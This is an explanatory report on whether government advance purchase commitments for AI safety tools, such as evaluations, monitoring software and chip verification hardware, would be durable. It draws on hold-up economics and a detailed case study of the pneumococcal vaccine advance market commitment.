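# Durability of government advance purchase commitments for AI safety tools

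## What governments promise to buy, and why AI safety suppliers want the promise

An advance purchase commitment is a buyer's promise to purchase a product that does not yet exist or has not yet been shown to work. Governments have made such promises for vaccines, medical supplies and energy, usually because they wanted a product that companies were slow to develop on their own. Economists call a promise an advance market commitment when it is open to any supplier whose product meets set terms, usually with a fixed price or subsidy. A promise to one named supplier is an advance purchase agreement.

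In recent years, a few researchers have suggested that governments make advance purchase commitments for AI safety tools, which are products and services for testing, monitoring, securing or verifying AI systems. Governments already buy some testing work, but they have bought few such tools in advance, so most of the evidence on whether these promises hold comes from other fields. A company considering building a tool because of such a promise needs to know how likely the buyer is to pay what the promise led the company to expect if the company delivers, and how much the company would recover if the buyer left early. Together, these make up the durability of the commitment.

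### Four kinds of tool

Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon, and red-teamers try to make it misbehave. Most of the cost is skilled people and computing time, and it recurs with each new model. The organisations are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts METR, one of the best-known evaluators, at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A single team can cost little by industry standards. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, listed $500,000 for a team at the nonprofit FAR.AI.

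Monitoring software watches a system in use. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, lists platforms that continuously collect a model's inputs, internal states and decisions, and "AI firewalls" that check what passes into and out of the model. Companies develop this software commercially, and venture capitalists pay for a good deal of it. As a rough guide to the scale, the median funding round for AI safety companies of all kinds was $30 million in the first five months of 2026, against $9 million in 2025, according to *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) by New Market Pitch, a market-research vendor.

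Secure computing infrastructure protects the data centres where developers train and run their models. Its main purpose is to keep thieves, including foreign intelligence services, away from a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. It includes tamper-resistant enclosures and techniques for computing on data without exposing it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a conference talk by Aarne, added tamper-evident cameras and access logs that outsiders could check. The hardware makes development expensive. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a single state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototyping perhaps tens of millions.

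Chip verification devices let a chip's owner prove what it is running to someone who does not trust them. Ammann and Dalrymple's essay for the Institute for Progress, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, describes an extra processor that sits in the AI chip's data path and authenticates what goes through it, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. A developer could then prove that a model had passed a given evaluation, or how much computation went into training it, without handing over the model. With the related design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the developer could also prove that the weights had only ever gone to specified devices. Ammann and Dalrymple estimated that a three-year programme costing about $30 million would develop the technology far enough for industry to take over.

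Network taps are simpler devices that stay outside the chip and copy the traffic inside a data centre so that an inspector can sample it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the upfront cost of the optical taps at roughly 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site. Fitting out one large site could cost more than the entire research programme for the chip device, so suppliers care a great deal about who will buy the hardware.

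### Push, pull and the strength of a promise

Push funding, such as a grant, pays for work in advance, while pull funding, such as a prize or a purchase, pays for the result. AI safety already has several push schemes. The UK government's Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing credits of up to £5 million, alongside investment from private funders. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The fund had over $10 million and chose one round of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

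*AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 blog post by Delaney, gives the usual conditions for choosing pull funding: the funder cannot tell in advance who will succeed, but can easily check whether someone has. Compute verification meets these conditions fairly well. Much alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, is hard to specify precisely enough. Pull funding also has drawbacks. Badly drawn terms encourage suppliers to satisfy the wording without serving its purpose, rivals withhold useful findings and duplicate one another's work, and a team without savings may be unable to wait for the money.

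Purchase promises differ enormously in what they oblige the buyer to do, and an invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that a firm must spend $30 million to develop a verification device, which it can then make for $2,000 and sell for $6,000. It has to sell 7,500 devices to recover its development costs. A government agency would like 10,000 of them, $60 million worth. From weakest to strongest, it could offer:

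- A statement of intent. The agency announces that it means to buy. It owes nothing, although the firm learns what the government wants and has something to show investors.
- A framework with a ceiling. The two sides agree prices and terms, and the agency may spend up to $60 million. It may also spend nothing. Press releases tend to quote the ceiling, which a hasty reader will take for income.
- A contract with a guaranteed minimum. The agency must order or pay for, say, 2,000 devices. The firm can count on $12 million of sales and a margin of $8 million, which leaves $22 million of its development costs uncovered.
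- A binding commitment with money set aside. The agency must buy all 10,000 if the device passes an acceptance test, the agreed check that decides whether a product qualifies for payment, and the $60 million is already in an account for that purpose. The margin is $40 million.

Even the last of these leaves the firm at risk. If it thinks its device has a 90% chance of passing, the expected margin is $36 million and the project is worth starting. If it also sees a 20% chance that the agency will back out and pay nothing, the expected margin drops to $28.8 million and the project no longer covers its costs. An exit payment, which a buyer owes the supplier for leaving early, could make the project worthwhile again. If the agency owed $10 million for a working device when it backed out, the expected margin would be $30.6 million. Raising the price by about $170 would also work, so doubts about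 durability can cost a government money even if it keeps every promise.

These calculations don't account for the delay before payment. Delaney argues that a funder with high investment returns does better to pay a prize later than a grant now. A commenter on the post replied that this holds only if the funder expects higher returns than the competitors do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize or purchase paid next year is worth £1 million today.

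### The case for public demand

A safety tool often protects people who never pay for it. If thieves use a stolen model to attack a hospital, the developer that saved on security bears only part of the loss. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that hurt their own business, such as bad customer service or car crashes. He expects gaps where the harm comes from nation-state attackers or from many AI agents interacting, since it is unclear who would be liable. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* makes the same argument about basic research, which it describes as a global public good with weak commercial incentives. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), investment in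 AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one version of the mechanism. A single provider chooses how much to spend on making a language model safer and bargains over access fees with several competing firms, which can then add their own safety training. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete. The provider may invest too little, because the fees do not fully compensate it for the value of its safety work to everyone else. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where one would expect this spillover to be largest, so his result supports the direction of the argument but does not measure the size of the effect.

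Spillovers give a government a reason to act, but buying tools is only one option. Taxpayers fund a purchase, whereas regulation and liability make the companies that create the risk pay. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, would add insurance and investors' due diligence, which put a price on risk without a public purchase.

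This objection is strong for tools that already exist but weak for those that don't, because no company can comply with a rule that requires a device nobody has built. Rules that require services can face a similar problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to undergo independent evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues note that this applies only to the extent that signatories can find qualified evaluators. Insurance also has gaps, since some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies.

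Advocates of public demand also argue that private demand is thin, or at least too uncertain to justify investment. In 2024 Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wrote that young companies faced unclear future regulation, doubt about which tools customers would want, and weak existing demand. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes growing demand for outside assessments but no suitable way to pay for them, and calls philanthropy an unpredictable stopgap. The Institute for Progress counted barely 50 people working on compute verification worldwide, even by an optimistic measure.

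Investors' behaviour is at least partial evidence against this. By New Market Pitch's count, they invested about $369 million in AI safety companies in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. Two of the advocates, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, also cited a forecast that the market would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year. A market growing that fast would hardly need a public customer.

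However, three deals made up over four fifths of the 2026 total, and about 89% of it went to evaluation, robustness and monitoring tools, which businesses buy for their own use. These figures are therefore weak evidence that anyone will finance verification hardware. Ammann and Dalrymple see demand for such hardware from developers, data centre operators and customers, but doubt that the market will supply it. They argue that none of the usual players has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and that the technology would arrive too late for the data centres of the next few years. If they are right that the obstacle is coordination, a shared research programme and a common standard might remove it as effectively as a purchase would.

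Another argument for these promises is that a known buyer attracts outside investment. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways pointed to NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, which paid $2 million in prizes and, by their account, spurred $20 million of investment. This single case does not show how much the teams would have spent without the prizes. A bigger problem is that many suppliers have no investors to attract. Private evaluators are typically nonprofits that must pay salaries before they have any results, so a grant or an ordinary contract with regular payments would probably help them more than a promise of later sales. Delaney suggests combining push and pull funding for innovators who cannot finance themselves. Where there are investors, they will put up money against a promise only if they expect the buyer to keep it.

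The case for advance purchase commitments looks strongest for verification hardware and the most secure data centres, and weaker for monitoring software and evaluations. Governments would be the natural customers for equipment that checks compliance with an international agreement. One scheme in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) depends on installing purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, which appears possible within a few years given a serious effort. A supplier of that hardware might have very few customers other than governments.

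### Who has proposed what

Delaney's proposal is the closest to a true purchase commitment. He suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to inference, meaning it could run finished models but not train new ones. The idea of refitting data centres this way comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its Plan A, which Kokotajlo defends in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down AI development. The devices are technically plausible, since MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would use network taps to tell inference from training. However, Delaney gives no price or quantity, suggests a prize for a working prototype as an alternative, and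 is writing for philanthropists rather than governments.

In a June 2025 memo, Kraprayoon recommended that the United States government use advance market commitments for technologies with clear milestones. His example was secure environments for large AI training workloads. He did not propose an amount. The recommendation takes up one sentence in a plan that consists mostly of research priorities, a consortium, quick grants and fellowships.

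In a 2024 briefing, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways asked the incoming British government for an initial £50 million of pull funding, to be matched by private donors, and £10 million of seed grants for tools at an earlier stage. They listed advance market commitments among the options, but their worked example was a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer prove facts about a model without revealing private data. They also wanted a three-year path to mandatory standards, and expected compliance to create further demand. Britain has since promised to buy AI chips in advance, but as computing hardware rather than as a safety tool.

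Brundage and colleagues recommend a different use of procurement, in which governments require an audit of the AI systems they buy. Accredited auditors would carry out the audit to a specified level of assurance, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence. Auditors would gain customers for as long as the rule lasted, but they would have no purchase promise from the government, which would be buying only the AI. Brundage and colleagues concede that some developers sell nothing to governments, and they regard procurement as a middle way between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing.

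The Institute for Progress's August 2026 report has the most extensive plan for verification technology. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, shared hardware for testing, a pilot data centre, and research programmes at two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It also proposes prizes, which philanthropists would fund and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead. In one contest, teams would win money for breaking a mock agreement undetected or for catching others who broke it. The plan would produce working prototypes, but it does not include a purchase or settle who would buy the first ten thousand devices.

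Among those who have suggested pull funding for AI safety, only Delaney mentions the risk that the money won't be there at the end. In a footnote, he advises setting up a prize through a reputable vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy. That is sound advice for a foundation, but a government is unlikely to go bankrupt. Its suppliers have more reason to worry that it will change its mind.

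## Why a government may break a promise that it had good reason to make

A government can have a good reason to promise a price and, a few years later, a good reason not to pay it. Suppose a firm must spend £12 million to develop a verification device, after which each device costs £2,000 to make, and a government wants 6,000 of them. The firm won't start for less than £4,000 a device, which covers £2,000 for production and a £2,000 share of the development cost. The government promises £5,000 a device, or £30 million in all. The firm therefore expects a margin of £18 million over its production costs, which leaves a profit of £6 million after development.

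Once the firm has developed the device, it cannot recover the £12 million by refusing to sell, so it is better off selling at any price above £2,000. The government can then offer £2,100 per device and get all 6,000 for £12.6 million. Its officials may have respectable motives, since they have other uses for public money and the supplier is charging two and a half times what the device costs to make. But a firm that foresees this offer will not develop the device, so the government will have nothing to buy.

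### Time inconsistency and hold-up

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best at the start but no longer best once other people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave patents as an example. After someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everybody copy it, but if a government always allowed this, there would soon be fewer inventions. Their other example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but people build houses because they know it will put up dams and levees once there are houses to protect.

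In their simplest model, the government sets one policy now and another later, and in between people decide how much to invest based on the current policy and the one they expect. At the later date, the government takes that investment as given and chooses the best policy from that point. It therefore ignores how expectations of its later policy affected the earlier investment. The size of this ignored effect is the change in investment caused by a change in expected policy, multiplied by the value to society of additional investment. Choosing the best policy at each date gives the best overall result only if that product is zero. For the device firm it is far from zero, because the expected price determines whether the device is made at all.

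In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government has fixed aims and considers the whole future, so electing wiser or more patient people would not solve the problem. The government lacks a mechanism that makes later policymakers take account of how expectations of their choices affected earlier decisions.

Hold-up occurs when a buyer takes advantage of money a supplier has already invested to force a lower price or walk away. The risk depends on how much the investment is worth to anyone else. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains how such investments change a relationship that began competitively. Ten firms might bid to develop the device, but once the winner has invested in something only this government wants, neither side can easily replace the other.

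Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, calculated how much a buyer can take from a supplier. In their example, a publisher leases a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day to run the press and another $4,000 a day to cover buying and installing it, so the owner just breaks even. Another publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the same service, so the first publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500 and take nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. Without the other publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere, where it would earn $1,000 a day after running costs, and the first publisher could take up to $3,000 a day.

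The device firm is in the same position. If data centre operators would buy all 6,000 devices at £3,500, the government could not force the price below that, and the firm would lose at most £3 million instead of £12 million. Monitoring software has such private customers, but verification hardware may have hardly any, so the risk of hold-up is greatest for the tools that most need a public buyer.

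Suppliers can also hold up buyers. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) gives the example of Fisher Body. In 1919 Fisher greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors, which protected that investment by agreeing to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. By Klein and colleagues' account, demand then soared, General Motors thought the price too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to the assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. A government that promised to buy only one firm's verification device could expect similar trouble over upgrades and repairs.

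### How much doubt a supplier can bear

Let q be the probability that the government leaves before the first order, and r the share of the £12 million development cost that it refunds if it does. Assume for now that the device is certain to work. The firm earns its £18 million margin with probability 1 − q, receives a refund of 12r with probability q, and spends £12 million either way. Its expected profit in millions of pounds is:

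18(1 − q) + 12qr − 12

This simplifies to 6 − q(18 − 12r), so the firm breaks even when q = 1/(3 − 2r).

| Share of development cost refunded | Chance of leaving at which the firm breaks even | Expected profit if the chance is 20% | Expected profit if the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 1/3 | £2.4m | −£1.2m |
| Half (r = 0.5) | 1/2 | £3.6m | £1.2m |
| All (r = 1) | No expected loss at any chance | £4.8m | £3.6m |

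With a full refund, the supplier cannot lose money, but it still forgoes its £6 million profit if the government withdraws. Technical risk makes the supplier less able to tolerate the risk of withdrawal. If the device has only a 90% chance of working and there is no refund, the break-even value of q, the probability that the government withdraws, falls from 33% to 26%.

Delay does more damage. If investors want a 10% annual return and the margin arrives three years after the spending, the margin is worth £13.5 million at the start, and the firm can bear only an 11% chance that the government will leave. After five years the margin is worth £11.2 million, so the firm would lose money even if the government were certain to keep its promise. A late refund also loses value. If the government repaid the whole £12 million after three years, without interest, the firm would still have an expected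 loss whenever the chance of the government leaving was above about 34%.

The formula also assumes that the investor cares only about the average result. A founder with £15 million in total might instead value every doubling of her wealth equally, which is a standard way to describe aversion to risk. She would end up with £21 million if the government kept its promise and £3 million if it withdrew without a refund, so she should refuse once q is above 17%. With half her costs refunded, she could accept a q of up to 40%. The refund more than doubles the risk she can take, whereas it raises the limit by only half for an investor who cares only about averages. A large fund with many unrelated investments is closer to the latter, unless several of its companies depend on the same government.

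### Why the shape of the promise matters

In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) built a formal model of advance market commitments centred on hold-up. They had helped design the pneumococcal vaccine commitment launched in 2009, and their results support the advice their expert group gave at the time.

In the model, a donor buys vaccine for a poor country from a single firm. The firm pays for its factory before it bargains with the donor, and its bargaining strength, β, is the share of the gains from trade it keeps. Making one more unit costs c, and the capacity to make it costs κ. If a single organisation ran the arrangement, it would add capacity until the last unit was worth c + κ to the donor. A separate firm with no commitment from the donor stops when the last unit is worth c + κ/β, because it pays for all of the capacity but keeps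 only part of what the capacity earns.

Suppose a device costs £2,000 to make, plus £1,000 for factory capacity. It is worth producing for any use the buyer values at more than £3,000. But a firm with half the bargaining power (β = ½) builds capacity only for uses worth more than £4,000, and one with almost no bargaining power builds nothing.

The obvious remedy, a fixed fund that pays a subsidy on each unit until the money runs out, can fail to increase capacity. Kremer and colleagues proved that it adds none when there is a single supplier whose product is nearly finished and unspent money earns interest inside the fund. A firm with a small factory collects the subsidy more slowly but still receives all of it, and the interest makes up for the delay. Under their alternative, a supplier that commits to 30% of the target supply can claim only 30% of the fund, so a bigger factory earns more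 subsidy. A contract that pays only for a specified quantity works better still and, in the model, produces the efficient amount of capacity. Paying for the factory directly would have the same effect, except that the firm might build a poor one and abandon it.

A product that is far from completion needs a different design, because the firm's main decision is whether to do the research at all, and the fund's size affects that decision more than its shape. Even the plain subsidy works if it is large enough. The firm keeps only a share β of the fund after bargaining, so the fund must equal the shortfall in research costs divided by β. A firm that is £6 million short and has half the bargaining power (β = 0.5) needs a £12 million fund.

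A buyer also finds it hard to specify what a good product would be before it exists. If the firm can meet the specification with something useless, the buyer has a reason to accept it, because doing so releases the locked money, which the buyer and the firm can then split. Kremer and colleagues therefore want the country that uses the vaccine to pay a small part of the price as a "kill switch", since it will not pay even a little for something it has no use for. For verification devices, the equivalent would be a contribution from the data centres that install them. That would work only if the operators wanted the devices, and they might prefer not to be inspected.

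Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, suggested that politicians may hesitate to work on a product that is far from completion because it pays off, if at all, after they have left office. The supplier has a related worry, since more elections will take place before it is paid. When a product is near completion, the firm knows its own costs and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer has to offer enough to attract a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm then makes a large profit, which critics can later call a giveaway and use as an argument for breaking the promise, even though the price was sensible when only the firm knew its costs.

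Network taps are close products by this standard, because the technology exists and the open question is how many to make, while the processor that sits in an AI chip's data path is a distant product. A government that wanted both would probably need two different commitments. Production capacity matters much less for software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

All these designs assume that the donor has already set the money aside so that it cannot be used for anything else. They help a government choose what to promise, but a supplier still has to judge whether the government will keep that promise.

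### What might keep a government to its word

A government that cheats one supplier may have to pay the next one more. Klein and colleagues argued that reputation keeps a business honest only while its future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating once. The device example gives a rough idea of the amounts. The government saves £18 million by forcing the price down to production cost. If suppliers then expect a 20% chance of the same treatment, with no refund, the lowest price that a similar firm could accept rises from £4,000 to £4,500, which adds £3 million to an order of 6,000. Even if the government kept its word from then on, it would take six such projects for the higher prices to cancel out the saving.

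Health departments may well make large purchases repeatedly, but a government that equips its data centres once has much less to lose by breaking its promise. Leaders also change, and *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness* (Rodrik and Zeckhauser, 1988) pointed out that a leader who accepts a loss today to build a reputation mostly benefits successors. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell a broken promise from a reasonable response to a surprise, and AI will produce many surprises that a government could use as an excuse.

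Repeat purchases from the same supplier should be a stronger safeguard, because the buyer still needs the firm it is tempted to cheat. This applies to evaluation, since every new model needs testing and an unpaid team can refuse the next job. The protection fails when both sides know which order is the last. The buyer can cheat on that order without consequence, so the supplier has no reason to trust it on the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. Klein and colleagues noted that a company may behave well even at the end because it can sell its brand name, but a minister has no such asset to sell.

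Courts can order a government to pay, which gives a domestic supplier with a clear contract substantial protection. But lawsuits are slow, and a small firm may run out of money before it wins, so the threat of delay can force a supplier to accept a lower price even when it has a valid legal claim. When Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium in the 1970s, nearly three years passed without a judgment, and the customers that settled accepted substantially less than their contracts entitled them to.

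No contract can cover every way a government might hurt a supplier. A government might pay the agreed £5,000 and then restrict exports of the device or demand expensive new certification. Rodrik and Zeckhauser describe host countries whose contracts barred them from raising taxes on foreign investors, and which used trade rules and limits on foreign executives instead. Foreign suppliers also usually have to bring their case in the government's own courts. Arbitration in a third country seems to help, and the international lawyers Rodrik and Zeckhauser consulted said states had a good record of obeying the awards. A law that requires the purchase is firmer than a minister's promise, but legislators can repeal it.

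Having a third party hold the money deals with the temptation more directly. If the £30 million is in an account that the government can never draw on for anything else, it saves nothing by beating the price down. The arrangement fails if unspent money returns to the treasury, because the government then gets back whatever it withholds. It also fails if the government and the account's administrator can agree to release the funds for another purpose. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, a plain subsidy from such an account gives the firm no reason to invest, but the commitment works if the firm can sue to stop the money being moved. Third-party funding also leaves open who decides whether the device is good enough, and a government that controls that decision can still refuse to pay.

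Rodrik and Zeckhauser observed that government is sluggish, with many agencies and a general preference for leaving things as they are. When payments continue by default, this inertia protects the supplier without anyone having to design a safeguard. If officials must approve the money again every year, it works against the supplier.

### The argument for keeping the freedom to leave

Governments also have to respond to events that nobody foresaw. Rodrik and Zeckhauser give the example of a constitutional rule requiring a balanced budget, which may be good for the economy in ordinary years but do great harm in a depression. Ideally the rule would bind only when the government was tempted to behave badly and lapse when circumstances had really changed, but they doubt that anyone could reliably tell these cases apart.

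This argument is especially strong for AI safety tools. A device designed for one generation of chips may not fit the next, researchers may find a way to defeat it, or an international agreement may require a different one. A government that had bound itself completely would have to buy 6,000 devices it knew were useless, and critics could fairly ask why it had not waited.

Exit payments remove much of the conflict, because the government can leave and the supplier still recovers its costs. But they should not be too generous. With a full refund, the device firm has a positive expected profit even if it thinks there is a 95% chance that the government will leave. It would therefore start work on a device that it expected nobody to want, and taxpayers would probably pay £12 million for it. If the firm could lose some of its own money, it would have a reason to consider whether the government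 will still need the device in three years.

A government may also sometimes have reason to continue a programme that looks like a failure. In *Governmental Failures in Evaluating Programs*, Glazer and Hassin (1994) modelled a government that sees only an unreliable sign of whether a programme is working, where the programme does better if people expect it to last. They found that the government should at times commit to continuing even when it believes the programme has failed. This could well apply to a verification standard, since chip makers and data centres will adapt to it only if they expect it to last, but it doesn't apply to a device that doesn't work.

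A government can make a commitment that is binding but temporary. Clymo and Lanteri (2016), in *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment*, studied successive governments that can each bind the future for only a limited period. In several standard models of taxation and debt, these commitments achieved as much as permanent ones, and often a single period was enough. Procurement is a different problem, but a government could apply the idea by binding itself for one generation of hardware and promising nothing about the next. The commitment would have to last long enough for the supplier to recover its costs. At £5,000 each, the device firm earns back its £12 million after 4,000 sales, so the government could guarantee those and decide later whether to buy the other 2,000.

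## A binding commitment with money set aside, for pneumococcal vaccine

In June 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which combined several of these safeguards. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The buyer was Gavi, an alliance of public and private organisations that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. Over the following decade, the suppliers that delivered received the promised subsidy, but the money set aside made up only about a fifth of a typical contract's value.

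### From the donors to the suppliers

According to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million and Canada $200 million, and the rest came from Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation. The donors paid the World Bank, either on a fixed schedule or as the programme needed the money. The Bank held the payments on its own balance sheet, recorded a matching liability, and passed the money to Gavi under the commitment's terms.

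The Bank also took on the risk that a donor would not pay. UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, had to sign binding contracts with manufacturers but could not take any financial risk itself, so the Bank guaranteed the fund. If a new Italian government had refused to pay, the Bank would have borne the loss, not the manufacturers.

The consultancy Dalberg carried out the final independent evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), and heard that the Bank's fees looked high for the protection they bought. Interviewees still thought the guarantee had been necessary at the time, because Gavi was less than ten years old and manufacturers had little experience of it. Dalberg thought Gavi might now manage without one. A government agency buying its first AI safety tool in advance would be closer to Gavi's position in 2009.

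Companies first registered, which did not oblige them to sell anything. UNICEF then invited offers, but it could not award more doses than Gavi expected countries to need in the first year of deliveries. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine matched a published profile, which covered the strains it had to protect against and its packaging. Each vaccine also needed WHO's approval. The committee accepted GSK's vaccine five weeks after WHO did, and Pfizer's the next day.

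### What one supplier could earn

Each supplier promised to deliver a set number of doses a year for ten years, at a long-term price of no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a proportional share of the $1.5 billion, so a supplier that promised 10% of the 200 million doses Gavi expected to need each year would receive 10% of the money. The fund paid this out as a top-up that raised the price to $7 a dose until the supplier's share ran out. After that, as Gavi explained to manufacturers, the supplier still had to deliver at the long-term price for the rest of its contract.

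GSK's first contract, signed in March 2010, was for 30 million doses a year, or 300 million in all. That was 15% of the target, so GSK's share of the fund was $225 million, enough to top up about 64 million doses by $3.50 each. If the long-term price had stayed at $3.50, GSK would have earned:

300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1,275 million

GSK lowered its price to $3.05 from 2017, while Gavi and campaigners were pressing both manufacturers for cuts. Pfizer had an identical first contract. The delivery schedule in Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* puts 286 million of their combined 600 million doses in the years through 2016. If GSK supplied half the doses each year, it sold 143 million at the old price and 157 million at the new one. Its revenue would then be about $1.2 billion, or $4.01 a dose, and it would have used up its top-up during 2013.

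Only $225 million of that $1.2 billion came from the money at the World Bank. Gavi paid most of the rest from its general budget, which it must raise from donors every few years, and the countries receiving the vaccine also contributed. In 2019, for example, Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million for pneumococcal vaccine, of which $74 million came from the World Bank fund.

No one had promised to buy all 300 million doses. UNICEF guaranteed only a small part of the contracted quantity, and when countries ordered less than expected, it moved the remaining doses to later years. The top-up reduced this risk because it was paid on the first doses. If countries had ordered only half of GSK's doses, the firm would still have received the full $225 million top-up. Its total revenue at the original price would have been $750 million, or 59% of what it would have earned by selling every dose.

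Delay was a bigger problem. GSK and Pfizer told Gavi's evaluators that the official forecasts overstated demand and understated how long countries would take to start vaccinating. Countries' annual purchases could differ by up to 20% from the needs they had stated at the start of the year. The manufacturers paid to store unsold doses, waited longer for their money, and came to rely on their own forecasts.

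### What the commitment achieved

Nicaragua became the first country to introduce a vaccine under the commitment in December 2010. Purchases rose from 7 million doses that year to 161 million in 2019. By the end of 2020, Gavi's eligible countries had received 1.16 billion doses, and 60 of the 73 had introduced the vaccine. Supply was short in the early years, partly because GSK had production problems in 2013 and delivered 14 million fewer doses than planned. Bangladesh and Nigeria each had to wait more than a year.

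Gavi's evaluators estimated that the vaccine saved 752,000 lives in its first 11 years in these countries. They expected a total of 1.4 to 2.6 million by 2030, well short of the seven million Gavi had aimed for. These estimates come from disease models and describe the effect of the vaccine. The effect of the commitment is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many doses these countries would have received without it.

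Kremer and colleagues addressed this question by comparing pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an advance market commitment. For each year after a vaccine's global introduction, they divided the coverage rate in Gavi's countries by the rate worldwide. Gavi's countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. To calculate how many children this affected, they multiplied the gap between the two ratios in each year by worldwide pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in Gavi's countries. If pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

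The comparison shows that pneumococcal vaccine spread unusually fast, but not why. Two vaccines are a very small sample, and they differ in more than how Gavi paid for them. Pneumococcus kills a great many children, and Gavi had decided to offer the vaccine in 2006, three years before the donors signed. The ratio also rises if other countries are slow to adopt a vaccine, whatever Gavi does. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, but argue that the vaccine is such good value, at $83 for each year of healthy life saved, that the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, recommended further checks of how robust the estimates are.

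The evaluators made a similar calculation and got 288,000 lives saved at the rotavirus vaccine's pace and 346,000 at the pace of the vaccine against Hib, another cause of meningitis. They called the comparison very imperfect. Their interviews also weaken the case for a large effect on demand, since few national officials knew much about the commitment. Officials had introduced the vaccine because of the number of deaths, encouragement from Gavi, and the doses then available.

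The commitment most plausibly made a difference to vaccine availability. GSK said it had invested $400 million in capacity, and Pfizer said it had invested more than $100 million. GSK told the evaluators that the guaranteed price had made it confident enough to invest. Both firms had planned some of this expansion before the launch, although the donors were already designing the commitment by then. Kremer and colleagues note that shortages of rotavirus vaccine were more severe than those of pneumococcal vaccine. The commitment probably made a good deal of supply available sooner, but nobody can say how much.

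### A cheaper vaccine arrives

Gavi had expected a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, to enter the market in 2015. WHO approved the institute's vaccine only in December 2019, and UNICEF signed a contract with it in June 2020 for 10 million doses a year over ten years. The price was $2 a dose in five-dose vials, 43% below the original $3.50 (Gavi, 2020).

| | GSK's first contract (2010) | Serum's contract (2020) |
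|---|---|---|
| Doses over ten years | 300 million | 100 million |
| Long-term price | $3.50, then $3.05 | $2.00 |
| Share of the fund | $225 million | $75 million |
| Doses sold at $7 | about 64 million (21%) | 15 million (15%) |
| Total revenue if countries order every dose | about $1.2 billion | $275 million |
| Average revenue per dose | $4.01 | $2.75 |

Both contracts carried a subsidy of 75 cents for each dose promised. Because Serum charged less, the fund added $5 to each of its early doses instead of $3.50, so Serum would collect its share sooner but would not collect more. The evaluators thought that this design, together with Serum's late arrival, probably explained why the suppliers competed so little on price.

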